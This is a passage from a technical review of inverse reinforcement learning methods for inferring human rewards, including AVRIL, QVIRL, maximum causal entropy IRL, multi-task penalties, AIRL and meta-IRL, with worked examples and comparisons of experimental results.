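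Bajgar and colleagues saw this sensitivity in a later test on a 3 × 3 grid, using a version of AVRIL that knew the dynamics. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where MCMC gave values between 40 and 64. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it was below 0.001 in eight states. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the posterior was close to the prior. The collapse can happen well below $\lambda = 1$ if training counts the third term once per action in each state but the second term only once per state.

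AVRIL can still be useful for imitation, because a robot can act on the learned Q-values without using the reward distribution. Chan and van der Schaar trained it on hospital records to predict when doctors would put intensive-care patients on a ventilator or give them antibiotics. AVRIL suits this problem because it needs no simulator, and an algorithm can't be allowed to experiment on patients. It predicted the doctors' decisions more accurately than the other methods they tested. The learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average. This is plausible, but it can't be checked because the doctors' true rewards are unknown.

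### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

QVIRL (Q-based variational IRL), a later method from Bajgar and colleagues, replaces AVRIL's single set of Q-values with a joint Gaussian distribution over Q-values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a list of numbers called an embedding. Actions with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values.

The correlations matter because choices depend only on differences between Q-values. Adding 5 to every Q-value in a state leaves the expert's behaviour there unchanged, so we may learn a lot about the differences from demonstrations and little about the overall level. If two Q-values each have a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 when they are independent and 0.45 when their correlation is 0.9.

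To get a distribution over rewards, QVIRL has to subtract the discounted maximum of several uncertain Q-values, and the maximum of Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Clark published in 1961. For two variables with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the mean of the maximum is exactly

$$\mu_1 \Phi(\nu) + \mu_2 \Phi(-\nu) + \omega\, \phi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\omega}$$

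Here $\omega$ is the standard deviation of their difference, $\phi$ is the standard bell curve, and $\Phi(\nu)$ is the area under it to the left of $\nu$. A similar formula gives the variance. QVIRL treats the maximum as a Gaussian with this mean and variance, applies the same formulas to it and the third action's value, and repeats this until it has included every action.

In state A of the two-state world, suppose the Q-values of the two actions have means of 9 and 8.1, standard deviations of 1, and no correlation. Their maximum then has a standard deviation of 0.86 and a mean of 9.22, which is above 9 because the second action may turn out to be better. If the Q-value of switching from B to A has a mean of 8.1, the mean reward for that switch is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9.22 = −0.20.

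Bajgar and colleagues also describe a simpler option that ignores every action except the one with the highest mean. In this example, it would put the value of A at 9 and the reward at 0, making the reward 0.20 too high. They recommend it as a starting point for programmers because it still works well in most cases.

The likelihood needs another approximation, because QVIRL has to average the Boltzmann formula over all the plausible Q-values, and this average has no exact formula. QVIRL uses

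$$p(a \mid s) \approx \left[\, \sum_{a'} \exp\left( -\frac{c\,(\mu_a - \mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1 + 3c^2 \omega_{aa'}^2 / \pi^2}} \right) \right]^{-1}$$

where $\mu_a$ is the mean Q-value of action $a$, and $\omega_{aa'}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the Q-values of $a$ and $a'$. Uncertainty makes the denominator larger and moves the probabilities closer together. With the two Q-values above and $c = 1$, the probability of the better action is 0.71 if we know the values exactly and 0.67 if they are independent with standard deviations of 1. With a correlation of 0.9 it is back at 0.71. Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with averages over 10,000 random samples and found it reasonably accurate, though less so at low correlations.

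QVIRL's training balances how well the Q-values explain the demonstrations against how far the resulting rewards are from the prior. Its objective differs slightly from that of standard variational inference because it uses the logarithm of the average likelihood rather than the average of the logarithm. This penalises uncertainty less, so the result may not be the closest Gaussian to the true posterior.

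In a finite world with known dynamics, Bayes' theorem determines the balance between the two terms. In continuous worlds, QVIRL checks the rewards only on batches of transitions, and the researcher again has to choose a weight $\lambda$.

### How close are the approximations?

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. Each grid had five demonstrations of at most five steps, so the expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference posterior. They chose the $\lambda$ that brought AVRIL closest to this reference on ten separate grids, which gave AVRIL an advantage.

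In the table, the distance from the reference is the average distance that probability must be moved to turn a method's posterior into the reference. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The cautious policy maximises the average return over the worst 10% of cases in each method's own posterior.

| Method | Distance from reference | True reward inside 90% interval | Return, mean reward | Return, cautious policy |
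|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 89% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 0.49 | 90% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 1.70 | 52% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

An accurate 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals did, but AVRIL's were far too narrow. Planning with AVRIL's mean reward performed worse than acting at random.

However, interval accuracy is easy to achieve in this experiment. Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the same distribution they used as QVIRL's prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also score about 90%. The returns and the distance from the reference are better evidence that QVIRL learned from the data.

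QVIRL was less accurate about unlikely but bad outcomes. When Bajgar and colleagues judged the policies by the worst 10% of cases in the reference posterior, QVIRL's cautious policy scored 49.7, hardly better than its ordinary policy's 49.0, while ValueWalk's cautious policy scored 62.1.

The simulated experts also chose their actions using the Boltzmann formula, with the same $c$ that the methods assumed. The results therefore show how well QVIRL approximates the posterior when the model of the expert is correct, but real people may not fit that model.

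QVIRL's uncertainty estimates were good enough to guide active learning on the grids. When the algorithm could choose the starting states for up to 30 further demonstrations, QVIRL improved almost as much as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten.

Bajgar and colleagues then trained QVIRL on the screen images of two Atari games, using 20 demonstrations per game. They compared it with IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values and gives no posterior. In Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7 and IQ-Learn scored 20.0. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701 and IQ-Learn scored 740. Both differences are within the margin of error. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

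These scores measure how well QVIRL plays, but they can't show whether its posterior over rewards is accurate, because there was no reference posterior for the Atari games. The prior also took some manual work, since Bajgar and colleagues combined several measures of image similarity and weighted them differently for each game.

### What several rewards would require

ValueWalk, AVRIL and QVIRL each infer one reward function. To share evidence between tasks, a multi-task version would need to learn the parameters of a shared prior along with the Q-values.

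A multi-task ValueWalk could alternate between updating the tasks and updating the population $\psi$, as in the previous section. It would update each task's Q-values and compute the rewards from them, so neither update would require planning. With twenty tasks on the 100-state grid, 10,000 rounds would take about eight seconds, plus the time for gradients and determinants, instead of 13 minutes.

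A multi-task QVIRL could fit a separate distribution $q_m$ for each task and maximise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big[ \log P(D_m \mid q_m) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_m(R_m) \,\|\, \psi(R_m)\big) \Big] + \log \eta(\psi)$$

where $P(D_m \mid q_m)$ is the approximate likelihood of task $m$'s demonstrations and $\eta$ is the hyperprior. QVIRL already does part of this for one task. In the spacecraft and highway simulations, Bajgar and colleagues learned the scale and smoothness of the prior together with the Q-values. With several tasks, the same parameters could be shared. This would choose a single best population, as empirical Bayes does, so with few tasks it would be overconfident about what people have in common.

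If the shared prior for the value of silver is a bell curve, its best mean is the average of the individual estimates. Its best variance is the average variance of each person's estimate plus the variance between the estimates. For example, if four people's estimates are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shared prior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.46.

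Errors in the individual posteriors would pass into this shared prior, and from there into the next round of posteriors. If nobody has been near the silver, each person's posterior for silver should equal the shared prior. If the method instead gives half the correct variance, as AVRIL would at $\lambda = 0.5$ in the calculation above, the next shared prior has half the variance too. After ten rounds its variance is about a thousandth of what it was, which implies, without any evidence, that everyone almost certainly values silver about equally. Accurate uncertainty therefore matters more with several tasks than with one.

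The shared prior also has to keep enough detail. Mandyam and colleagues gave AVRIL a prior based on the known rewards of other tasks, but this prior had a large variance and produced erratic results. Their formula gives the prior the same mean and variance for every state and action, so it contains no information about which states people tend to value.

Another way to infer several rewards is to keep each one very simple. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain behaviour by a set of subgoals, each with its own simple reward. This can describe a round trip, which ends where it began. *Scalable reward learning from demonstration* (2015) modifies an algorithm of this kind so that it no longer computes optimal values or divides continuous states into cells. Subgoals are better suited to tasks such as visiting a series of places than to describing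 a commuter who weighs speed against cost and crowding throughout the journey.

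## What is gained by estimating one reward per task instead of a posterior?

Estimating one good reward per task takes far fewer planning runs than finding all the plausible ones. The most common method of this kind is maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Habryka extended to several tasks with a one-line penalty. But we can't tell from a single estimate which parts come from the demonstrations and which are guesses.

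### Matching what the expert collects

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $\theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights. A policy's feature totals are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average:

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

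The return of a policy $\pi$ is $\theta^\top F(\pi)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of reward weights and $F(\pi)$ is the policy's feature totals, so two policies with the same totals earn the same return for any weights. A robot that matches the expert's totals therefore does as well as she does under her own reward, even if that reward is unknown.

Many policies can match the same totals. If two routes to the gold have identical features, any split between them will do. Ziebart and colleagues choose the policy that is as random as possible, which here means taking each route half the time:

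$$\max_\pi H(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; F(\pi) = F(D), \qquad H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$F(D)$ is the average of the feature totals over the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues prove that this policy also has the smallest worst-case log loss for predicting an expert's actions when we know only the expert's feature totals.

So far there is no reward in the problem. It appears when we attach a multiplier to each feature constraint:

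$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = H(\pi) + \theta^\top\left(F(\pi) - F(D)\right)$$

For fixed $\theta$, the best policy maximises $\theta^\top F(\pi)$ plus its entropy. This is the soft planning problem from the first section, with the multipliers as reward weights. Its best attainable value is the soft value of the starting state, so we can find the weights by maximising

$$J(\theta) = \theta^\top F(D) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{soft}}_\theta(s_0)\right], \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = F(D) - F(\pi_\theta)$$

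The gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the policy's. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the current weights.
2. Follow the resulting policy forward and compute its feature totals.
3. Raise the weight of every feature that the expert collects more of than the policy does, and lower the others.

Suppose someone stands at a fork with gold on one side and silver on the other, and each recording contains a single step. Let $\theta$ be the value of gold minus the value of silver. She takes the gold in 80 of 100 recordings. At $\theta = 0$ the policy gives gold a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and $\theta$ rises. It stops rising at $\log 4$, about 1.39, where that probability reaches 0.8.

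### Luck is not a choice

Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the expert's choices, given what she knew at the time. Maximum entropy IRL, an earlier method, works with the probability of whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer show that extending it naively to random environments makes the expert appear risk-seeking.

For example, suppose a safe path has a return of 1, and a shortcut has a return of 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. If we weight each trajectory by its probability times the exponential of its return, the shortcut gets 85% of the total weight, almost all of it from the rare return of 5. The causal version uses the shortcut's average return of −4 instead, which gives the shortcut a probability of 0.7%.

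Luck in the demonstrations can still affect the estimate. Suppose a walker can either stay away from a lava pool or walk along its edge, where she slips in 10% of the time. In the only recording, she walks along the edge and slips. Her total for lava is 1, but no policy can average more than 0.1, so the gradient keeps raising the weight for lava. A likelihood would depend only on her decision to walk along the edge.

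In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that feature matching and maximum likelihood agree on finite data if the dynamics are deterministic. With random dynamics, they agree only on average. The feature-matching problem is still convex, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a poor local solution, whereas the likelihood is generally not convex.

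### Faster, but with one answer

On the 100-state grid from earlier, 500 gradient steps would take two seconds of planning and at most another two to follow the policies forward, compared with 40 seconds for PolicyWalk's 10,000 proposals. The algorithm still plans repeatedly, but it uses the gradient to decide how to change the rewards, so it doesn't have to search for them at random.

Bajgar and colleagues note that large-scale applications, such as navigation in Google Maps and self-driving cars in heavy traffic, generally learn only a point estimate of the reward.

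Noisy demonstrations are not a serious obstacle either. Ziebart and colleagues simulated five flights by an unsteady controller meant to keep a helicopter hovering. The controller that was optimal for their learned cost function performed at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. A competing method did poorly because it searched for a cost function that made the unsteady flights optimal, but none existed.

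Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the estimate improves quickly with data. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the model, then for $d$ feature weights and a large number $n$ of demonstrations,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\theta - \theta)^\top \mathsf{H}\,(\hat\theta - \theta)\right] \approx \frac{d}{n}$$

The matrix $\mathsf{H}$ measures the objective's curvature in each direction, so each error is weighted by how much it changes behaviour. The squared error is proportional to the number of unknown weights divided by the number of demonstrations.

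The same theory provides error bars, so a single estimate can still come with some measure of uncertainty without a posterior. At the fork, 100 recordings with 80 golds give $\theta$ a standard error of 0.25, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops debiased estimators and statistical inference for quantities such as the value of a fixed policy.

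But these error bars need plenty of data, and multi-task IRL is most useful when there is little. If we have only two recordings and the agent takes the gold in both, no finite $\theta$ makes the policy take the gold every time, so the estimate grows without limit and has no standard error. Ziebart and colleagues mention penalising large weights as a remedy for small samples. This makes the estimate finite, but its value then depends on the penalty.

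The Atari experiments of Bajgar and colleagues show another drawback of a point estimate. QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn, which gives no posterior, but it predicted unseen expert actions better. The log-likelihood of those actions was −2.1 for QVIRL and −12.4 for IQ-Learn in Pong, and −5.2 and −9.0 in Space Invaders. QVIRL averages over plausible Q-values, so it is less likely to put high probability on an action the expert doesn't take.

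### A penalty that pulls the tasks together

Gleave and Habryka assume that most tasks have weights close to the average over tasks, $\bar\theta$. For each task $i$, the objective to maximise is

$$J_i(\theta_i) = \theta_i^\top F(D_i) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{soft}}_{\theta_i}(s_0)\right] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta_i - \bar\theta \rVert^2$$

and its gradient, with $\bar\theta$ held fixed, is

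$$\nabla J_i(\theta_i) = F(D_i) - F(\pi_{\theta_i}) - \lambda(\theta_i - \bar\theta)$$

The algorithm recomputes $\bar\theta$ from the current estimates as it goes along. A larger $\lambda$ pulls the tasks together more strongly.

This objective matches the gradient that Gleave and Habryka print, but not the objective they print above it, which adds the penalty to the log-likelihood. The minus sign in their gradient is correct, because maximising the printed objective would favour weights far from the average, and minimising it would make the demonstrations as improbable as possible.

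The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on $\bar\theta$, so it imitates the shared population in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's hierarchical model. But it treats the centre as known, and the researcher has to choose $\lambda$, which sets how much tasks are assumed to vary. We can't find $\lambda$ by maximising the joint probability density of the weights and the data. If we make every task's weights identical and shrink the prior's variance towards zero, the density grows without limit, however badly a common reward fits the demonstrations. The hierarchical model avoids this by averaging over possible rewards instead of picking the best ones.

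A point estimate also doesn't show how much evidence supports each weight. Suppose one person never goes near the lava, and the policy for her estimated reward doesn't either. The first two terms of the gradient are then zero for lava, so her weight for it settles at the average. We would get the same weight if a hundred of her detours had confirmed it, so a robot can't tell from the estimate that it should ask her about lava.

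### How quickly the pull fades

Gleave and Habryka's printed objective also differs from their gradient in that it sums the log-likelihood over trajectories, while the gradient uses the average. This difference changes how the method behaves as data accumulate.

Return to the fork, and suppose a new person takes the gold half the time, so that her own data point to $\theta = 0$. The average over tasks is 1, and $\lambda = 0.5$. With the average over $N$ trajectories, the gradient is zero when

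$$0.5 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}} = 0.5\,(\theta - 1)$$

With the sum, the left-hand side is $N$ times as large. The solutions are:

| Data term | After 2 trajectories | After 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over trajectories | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Average over trajectories | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With the sum, the estimate starts about halfway between her data and the other tasks, and after 100 trajectories it depends almost entirely on her data. If we use the average instead, the estimate stays two-thirds of the way towards the other tasks, however many trajectories we observe.

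In Bayesian terms, the summed version has a fixed prior with variance $1/\lambda$. The averaged version has a prior with variance $1/(\lambda N)$, which narrows with each demonstration she provides. Dividing $\lambda$ by $N$ in the averaged version's gradient would restore the fixed prior.

The effect is larger for rarely visited states if each state has its own reward. Near the solution, the data's share of the estimate is roughly $h/(h+\lambda)$ with the average and $Nh/(Nh+\lambda)$ with the sum, where $h$ is the curvature that one trajectory contributes. For a state that 1% of trajectories visit, $h$ is about 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $N = 1{,}000$ demonstrations, the data's share would be about 99% with the sum and 9% with the average.

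Another drawback of a squared penalty is that it pulls a task's estimate harder the further that estimate is from the others, which is a problem when one task is unlike the rest. *Optimal Multitask Linear Regression and Contextual Bandits under Sparse Heterogeneity* (2023) lists penalties of this type among the popular multi-task methods and says sharing can help when the tasks' parameters are close.

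*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) uses a non-smooth penalty to handle tasks that differ more. Penalising the distance from the average instead of its square keeps the pull toward the average equally strong at any distance. For example, suppose $h = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a task's own data suggest a weight 10 away from the average. The squared penalty reduces that distance to 6.7, while the unsquared penalty reduces it only to 9.5. If the data suggest a weight within 0.5 of the average, the unsquared penalty sets the estimate to exactly the average.

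### The gridworld experiment

Gleave and Habryka tested their penalty on a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold, silver and walls. A step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. The three reward functions represent someone who wants gold, someone who wants silver and someone who wants both.

For each experiment, the researchers picked one reward as the target and gave the algorithm between 1 and 100 trajectories for it, plus 1,000 for each of the other two tasks. They also gave it the dynamics but not the contents of the cells, so it had to learn a separate reward for every cell. They scored each inferred reward by finding its optimal policy and measuring that policy's value under the true reward. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

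With the penalty, two trajectories were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and one was enough in the best run. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 even in its best run, and several runs still had negative total rewards after 100 trajectories. Pooling the demonstrations worked only for the expert who wants both metals, which is unsurprising given that the pool contained 2,000 trajectories from the other tasks and at most 100 from the target.

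The abstract describes this as one-shot learning of a problem that otherwise takes hundreds of demonstrations. A typical run is closer to two-shot, and the single-task comparison stopped at 100 demonstrations.

Without any target demonstrations, every method failed for the gold-seeker and the silver-seeker. When the target is the silver-seeker, the other two experts both want gold and only one of them also wants silver, so their average reward favours gold. One or two demonstrations of walking to the silver were enough to correct this.

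Gleave and Habryka tried penalty strengths of $\lambda$ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the choice mattered most with few trajectories. In that case, 0.1 gave the highest average score and the least variation between seeds. The other two values gave erratic results. One would expect this from the weakest penalty with so little data. Gleave and Habryka suspect that the strongest penalty made the estimate too sensitive to the particular trajectories recorded for the other tasks. With 20 trajectories, all three values gave near-optimal results.

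They chose $\lambda = 0.1$ on the same grid where they then compared the methods, which favours their method somewhat. But even with a badly chosen $\lambda$, their method needed fewer than half as many trajectories as the best single-task run, so tuning can't explain the whole difference.

### How far the result carries

The experiment is good evidence that pulling the estimate towards the average works when the average is already mostly right, as it is here. The 2,000 trajectories from the other tasks show where the lava is and that everyone avoids it, so the new expert only has to show which metal she wants. If the experts had also disagreed about lava or grass, the average would have been a worse starting point, and two trajectories might have given no information about the cells where it was wrong.

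Single-task IRL was also at a disadvantage because the algorithm wasn't told which type of object each cell contains. It had to learn one weight per cell, which meant up to 81 unknowns instead of five. By the $d/n$ formula, which is only a rough guide here because steps can slip, that alone could multiply the number of trajectories it needs by 16. Gleave and Habryka withheld these features to make the task harder, but this also made sharing more valuable. They don't report a single-task baseline with a penalty towards zero, which would have separated the benefit of sharing from the benefit of having any penalty.

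The method saves trajectories on new tasks, provided that older tasks already have many. For three tasks, it used more than 2,000 trajectories in total, though the researchers did not test whether the other two tasks needed 1,000 each. With a thousand similar tasks, if two had 1,000 trajectories each and the other 998 had two each, the total would be about 4,000, compared with at least 50,000 if every task needed 50.

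The experts were simulated with the same soft planning model that the algorithm assumes, so they made only the kinds of mistakes that model describes, whereas real people make others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees still hold when the model is wrong, but the estimate then converges to the weights whose predicted behaviour is closest to the expert's, and those weights may not match the expert's real preferences.

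A separate reward for every cell is also of limited use when the environment changes. A robot can use the same rewards to plan a route around a new wall, but if the lava is moved, those rewards lead the robot to avoid cells that are now safe and cross cells that now contain lava.

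## Do multi-task methods work with neural networks and unknown dynamics?

Multi-task methods with neural networks can imitate experts well in simulated robot tasks, even when the algorithm doesn't know the dynamics. Recovering a reward that can train a new agent is harder, and a method can imitate well without doing so. Imitation tests score the policy from the original training run, while reuse tests train a new policy on the learned reward, ideally in a changed environment. The main methods date from 2017 to 2024, so their scores are more useful for comparing them with one another than for judging what is possible today.

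### A policy and a reward network trained against each other

Most of these methods build on adversarial IRL (AIRL). Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for problems where nobody can write down the dynamics or a list of features. It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the policy:

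$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $f$ is a neural network that takes the raw state and action as inputs. After training, $f$ is the learned reward. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment or a simulator and record what happens.
2. Adjust $f$ so that $D$ is high for the expert's steps and low for the policy's.
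3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, using $\log D - \log(1 - D)$ as the reward.

The reward in step 3 equals $f - \log \pi$, which is the learned reward plus a bonus for randomness, so training the policy on it solves the soft planning problem from the first section. The algorithm doesn't need the transition probabilities, because running the policy produces samples from them. It also avoids planning from scratch for each new reward, because it improves the policy only slightly each time $f$ changes.

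At the fork from the previous section, suppose the expert takes the gold 80% of the time and the policy takes it 50% of the time. The best discriminator $D$ outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 for gold and 0.29 for silver. The policy's reward is then 0.47 for gold and −0.92 for silver, so it shifts towards gold. Training settles when the policy also takes the gold 80% of the time and $D$ is 0.5 for both metals. Then $f$ is $\log 0.8$ for gold and $\log 0.2$ for silver, a difference of $\log 4$, which is the same result as with feature matching.

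AIRL imitates experts about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a similar method whose discriminator does not contain a reward. With 50 demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant" running, AIRL scored 1,239, GAIL 1,359 and the expert 1,538.

### A reward for copying the expert

Once training has converged, $f(s,a)$ is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is a valid reward in the original environment, but it scores each action by how often the expert took it in that state, which may not help in other environments.

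Suppose the gold-seeker moves along the five-cell corridor by pressing buttons marked "left" and "right", with $c = 10$ as before. In cell 3, $f$ is −0.17 for "right" and −1.88 for "left". Now suppose the wiring is swapped, so that each button moves the agent the opposite way. Pressing "right" twice takes a new agent to the silver, for a discounted total of −0.17, and pressing "left" twice takes it to the gold, for −3.7. An agent trained on $f$ therefore goes to the silver. A reward of 1 for reaching the gold cell would have led it to the gold with either wiring.

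Fu and colleagues' remedy is to split the network in two:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The $h$ terms are potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of $f$ that depends on the dynamics of the expert's environment. The reward to keep is $g$, which depends only on the state. In a deterministic environment where the true reward also depends only on the state, $g$ recovers that reward up to a constant.

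The proof also requires that a chain of links connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if both can directly follow some common state. The corridor fails this condition because a walker who moves at every step alternates between odd and even cells. It would meet the condition if she could also stand still.

Fu and colleagues tested reuse by moving the wall in a small maze. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced agents that reached the goal. They also disabled and shrank two of the ant's legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned on the original ant scored −59.

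The restriction makes some behaviour harder to imitate. On HalfCheetah, another benchmark with a two-legged running robot, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840. A state-only reward can't directly penalise an action, such as using a lot of force.

### Sharing a starting point instead of an average

One could give each task its own reward network and penalise the distance between the networks' parameters, as Gleave and Habryka did with reward weights in their gridworld. They point out that this may not bring the rewards themselves closer, because some parameters can affect the reward much more than others.

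Suppose two people want gold and dislike lava to exactly the same degree. In the first person's network, unit 1 detects gold and adds 1 to the reward, and unit 2 detects lava and subtracts 1. The second person's network has the same units in the opposite order, so it computes the same rewards. Averaging the two networks' parameters gives a network in which both units respond equally to gold and lava and have output weights of zero, so its reward is zero everywhere. A penalty on distance from the average would pull both networks towards this one, even though the two people have the same preferences.

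Gleave and Habryka instead look for a starting network that is quick to adapt to any of the tasks. This is a form of meta-learning, which uses experience of many tasks to make learning a new one faster. Their method uses an algorithm called Reptile. Starting from random parameters $\phi$, it repeats the following loop:

1. Pick a task at random and copy $\phi$ into that task's reward network.
2. Run $N$ steps of AIRL on the task's demonstrations, which changes the parameters to $\theta_N$.
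3. Move the starting point part of the way there: $\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha(\theta_N - \phi)$.

For a new task, AIRL starts from the final $\phi$. Training $\phi$ with $N = 1$ step is much like ordinary training on all the tasks together, while training with more steps approximates a method that explicitly optimises the network's performance after adaptation.

AIRL also needs a policy, and Gleave and Habryka tried two ways of providing one. The first starts each task with a random policy, which they expect to work only where random behaviour reaches most of the states. The second keeps a separate policy for each task, but with many tasks these policies can become outdated because the starting network changes between visits to the same task.

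### The two-flag mountain car

Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a car in a valley with a flag on each hilltop. Reaching the goal flag gives a reward of 100, reaching the decoy gives a reward of -100, and either ends the episode. Using the engine also reduces the reward.

In the fixed version, the goal is always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. Both meta-learning and single-task AIRL found near-optimal policies. One trajectory is enough to show which way to drive, so meta-learning had almost nothing to improve.

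In the variable version, the goal is the blue flag in one task and the red flag in the other, and the flags switch sides at random between episodes. Single-task AIRL could not reliably find a good policy even with 100 trajectories. Meta-learning failed too, as one would expect, because Reptile can only learn a useful starting point if AIRL makes progress on the individual tasks. The experiment provides little evidence about meta-learning itself, since one version was too easy and AIRL could not solve the other.

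Gleave and Habryka suggest, but did not test, that AIRL struggles because the expert's behaviour has two modes, driving left and driving right, and AIRL works well only when there is one. They suspect a problem familiar from generative adversarial networks, where the generator learns to produce only some of the kinds of example in the data. A car that always drove to the same side would reach the goal half the time and average about zero, before engine costs. But the state includes the positions of both flags, so the correct direction is always clear within an episode. A policy network could therefore represent the right behaviour, and the difficulty seems to be in training it.

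They also found that the learned rewards were hard to reuse. Even when the policy trained alongside a reward performed well, training a new policy on that reward failed from most random starting points. They attribute this to the reward network overfitting to the policy it was trained with. In adversarial training, the reward only has to correct that policy's current mistakes. A new policy makes different mistakes early in training, and the finished reward may not help correct them.

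### A prior learned from other tasks

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learn a starting point, but they optimise it directly. They divide each training task's demonstrations into two sets and choose the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\right)$$

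where $L_i$ is the negative log-likelihood of task $i$'s demonstrations. In words, a gradient step on the first set should produce a reward that explains the second set well. For simple models, starting at $\theta$ and taking only a few steps is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$. For deep networks, Xu and colleagues call this a coarse approximation.

The reward network can take images as input, but the method uses ordinary maximum entropy IRL, so it needs a finite set of states and known dynamics. It plans for each reward instead of training a policy alongside the reward, which removes one cause of the retraining failures.

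One test used a game-like world where the agent had to reach one object, avoid two others and prefer some kinds of ground. The reward learned from demonstrations in one layout was tested in a new layout of the same objects. With only a few demonstrations, starting from the meta-learned parameters worked much better than starting from random ones. With 20 or more demonstrations, the random start did about as well.

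In the other test, an agent in simulated houses had to go to an object or carry one to another place. The table gives the percentage of new tasks that the optimal policy for the learned reward completed, after five demonstrations per task in houses also used in training.

| Starting point | Carrying | Going to an object | Overall, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.4 | 87.9 | 65.4 |
| Trained on all tasks together | 37.3 | 83.7 | 60.8 |
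| Meta-learned | 52.3 | 90.7 | 77.3 |

The last overall figure doesn't fit the other two in its row. The overall figures in the other rows weight the two kinds of task about equally, and the same weighting would give the meta-learned version about 72%. Its published score in unfamiliar houses, 82.6%, should likewise be about 80%, compared with 76.5% when training from scratch. The overall gains are probably about six points in familiar houses and three in unfamiliar ones, roughly half of what the published totals suggest. The improvement on carrying tasks is still substantial. Ordinary training on all the tasks together gave a worse starting point than random parameters, so pooling the tasks hurt performance here too.

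### Inferring the task from one demonstration

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents PEMIRL, a method that combines several tasks with unknown dynamics. It uses one reward network $f(s,a,m)$ for all the tasks, where $m$ is a short list of numbers that describes the task. A second network, $q(m \mid \tau)$, infers $m$ from a demonstration $\tau$. The training demonstrations need no labels.

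AIRL alone could learn to ignore $m$ and produce one average reward. To prevent this, PEMIRL also maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(m \mid \tau)\right]$$

over trajectories $\tau$ generated by following the reward for a known $m$. This term is large only if $q$ can recover $m$ from the behaviour, so different values of $m$ have to produce different behaviour. In the corridor, $m$ might come to be positive for walks to the gold and negative for walks to the silver. One new walk to the gold would then give a positive $m$, and with it a reward function for gold.

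Yu and colleagues compared PEMIRL with Meta-InfoGAIL, a version of GAIL that also infers a task variable. They gave each method one demonstration of a new goal in their maze. They then moved the barrier to the other side, tested the old policies, and trained new policies on the learned rewards. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Original maze | Barrier moved, old policy | Barrier moved, new policy |
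|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | −28.9 | −9.0 |
| Expert | −5.2 | – | −5.4 |

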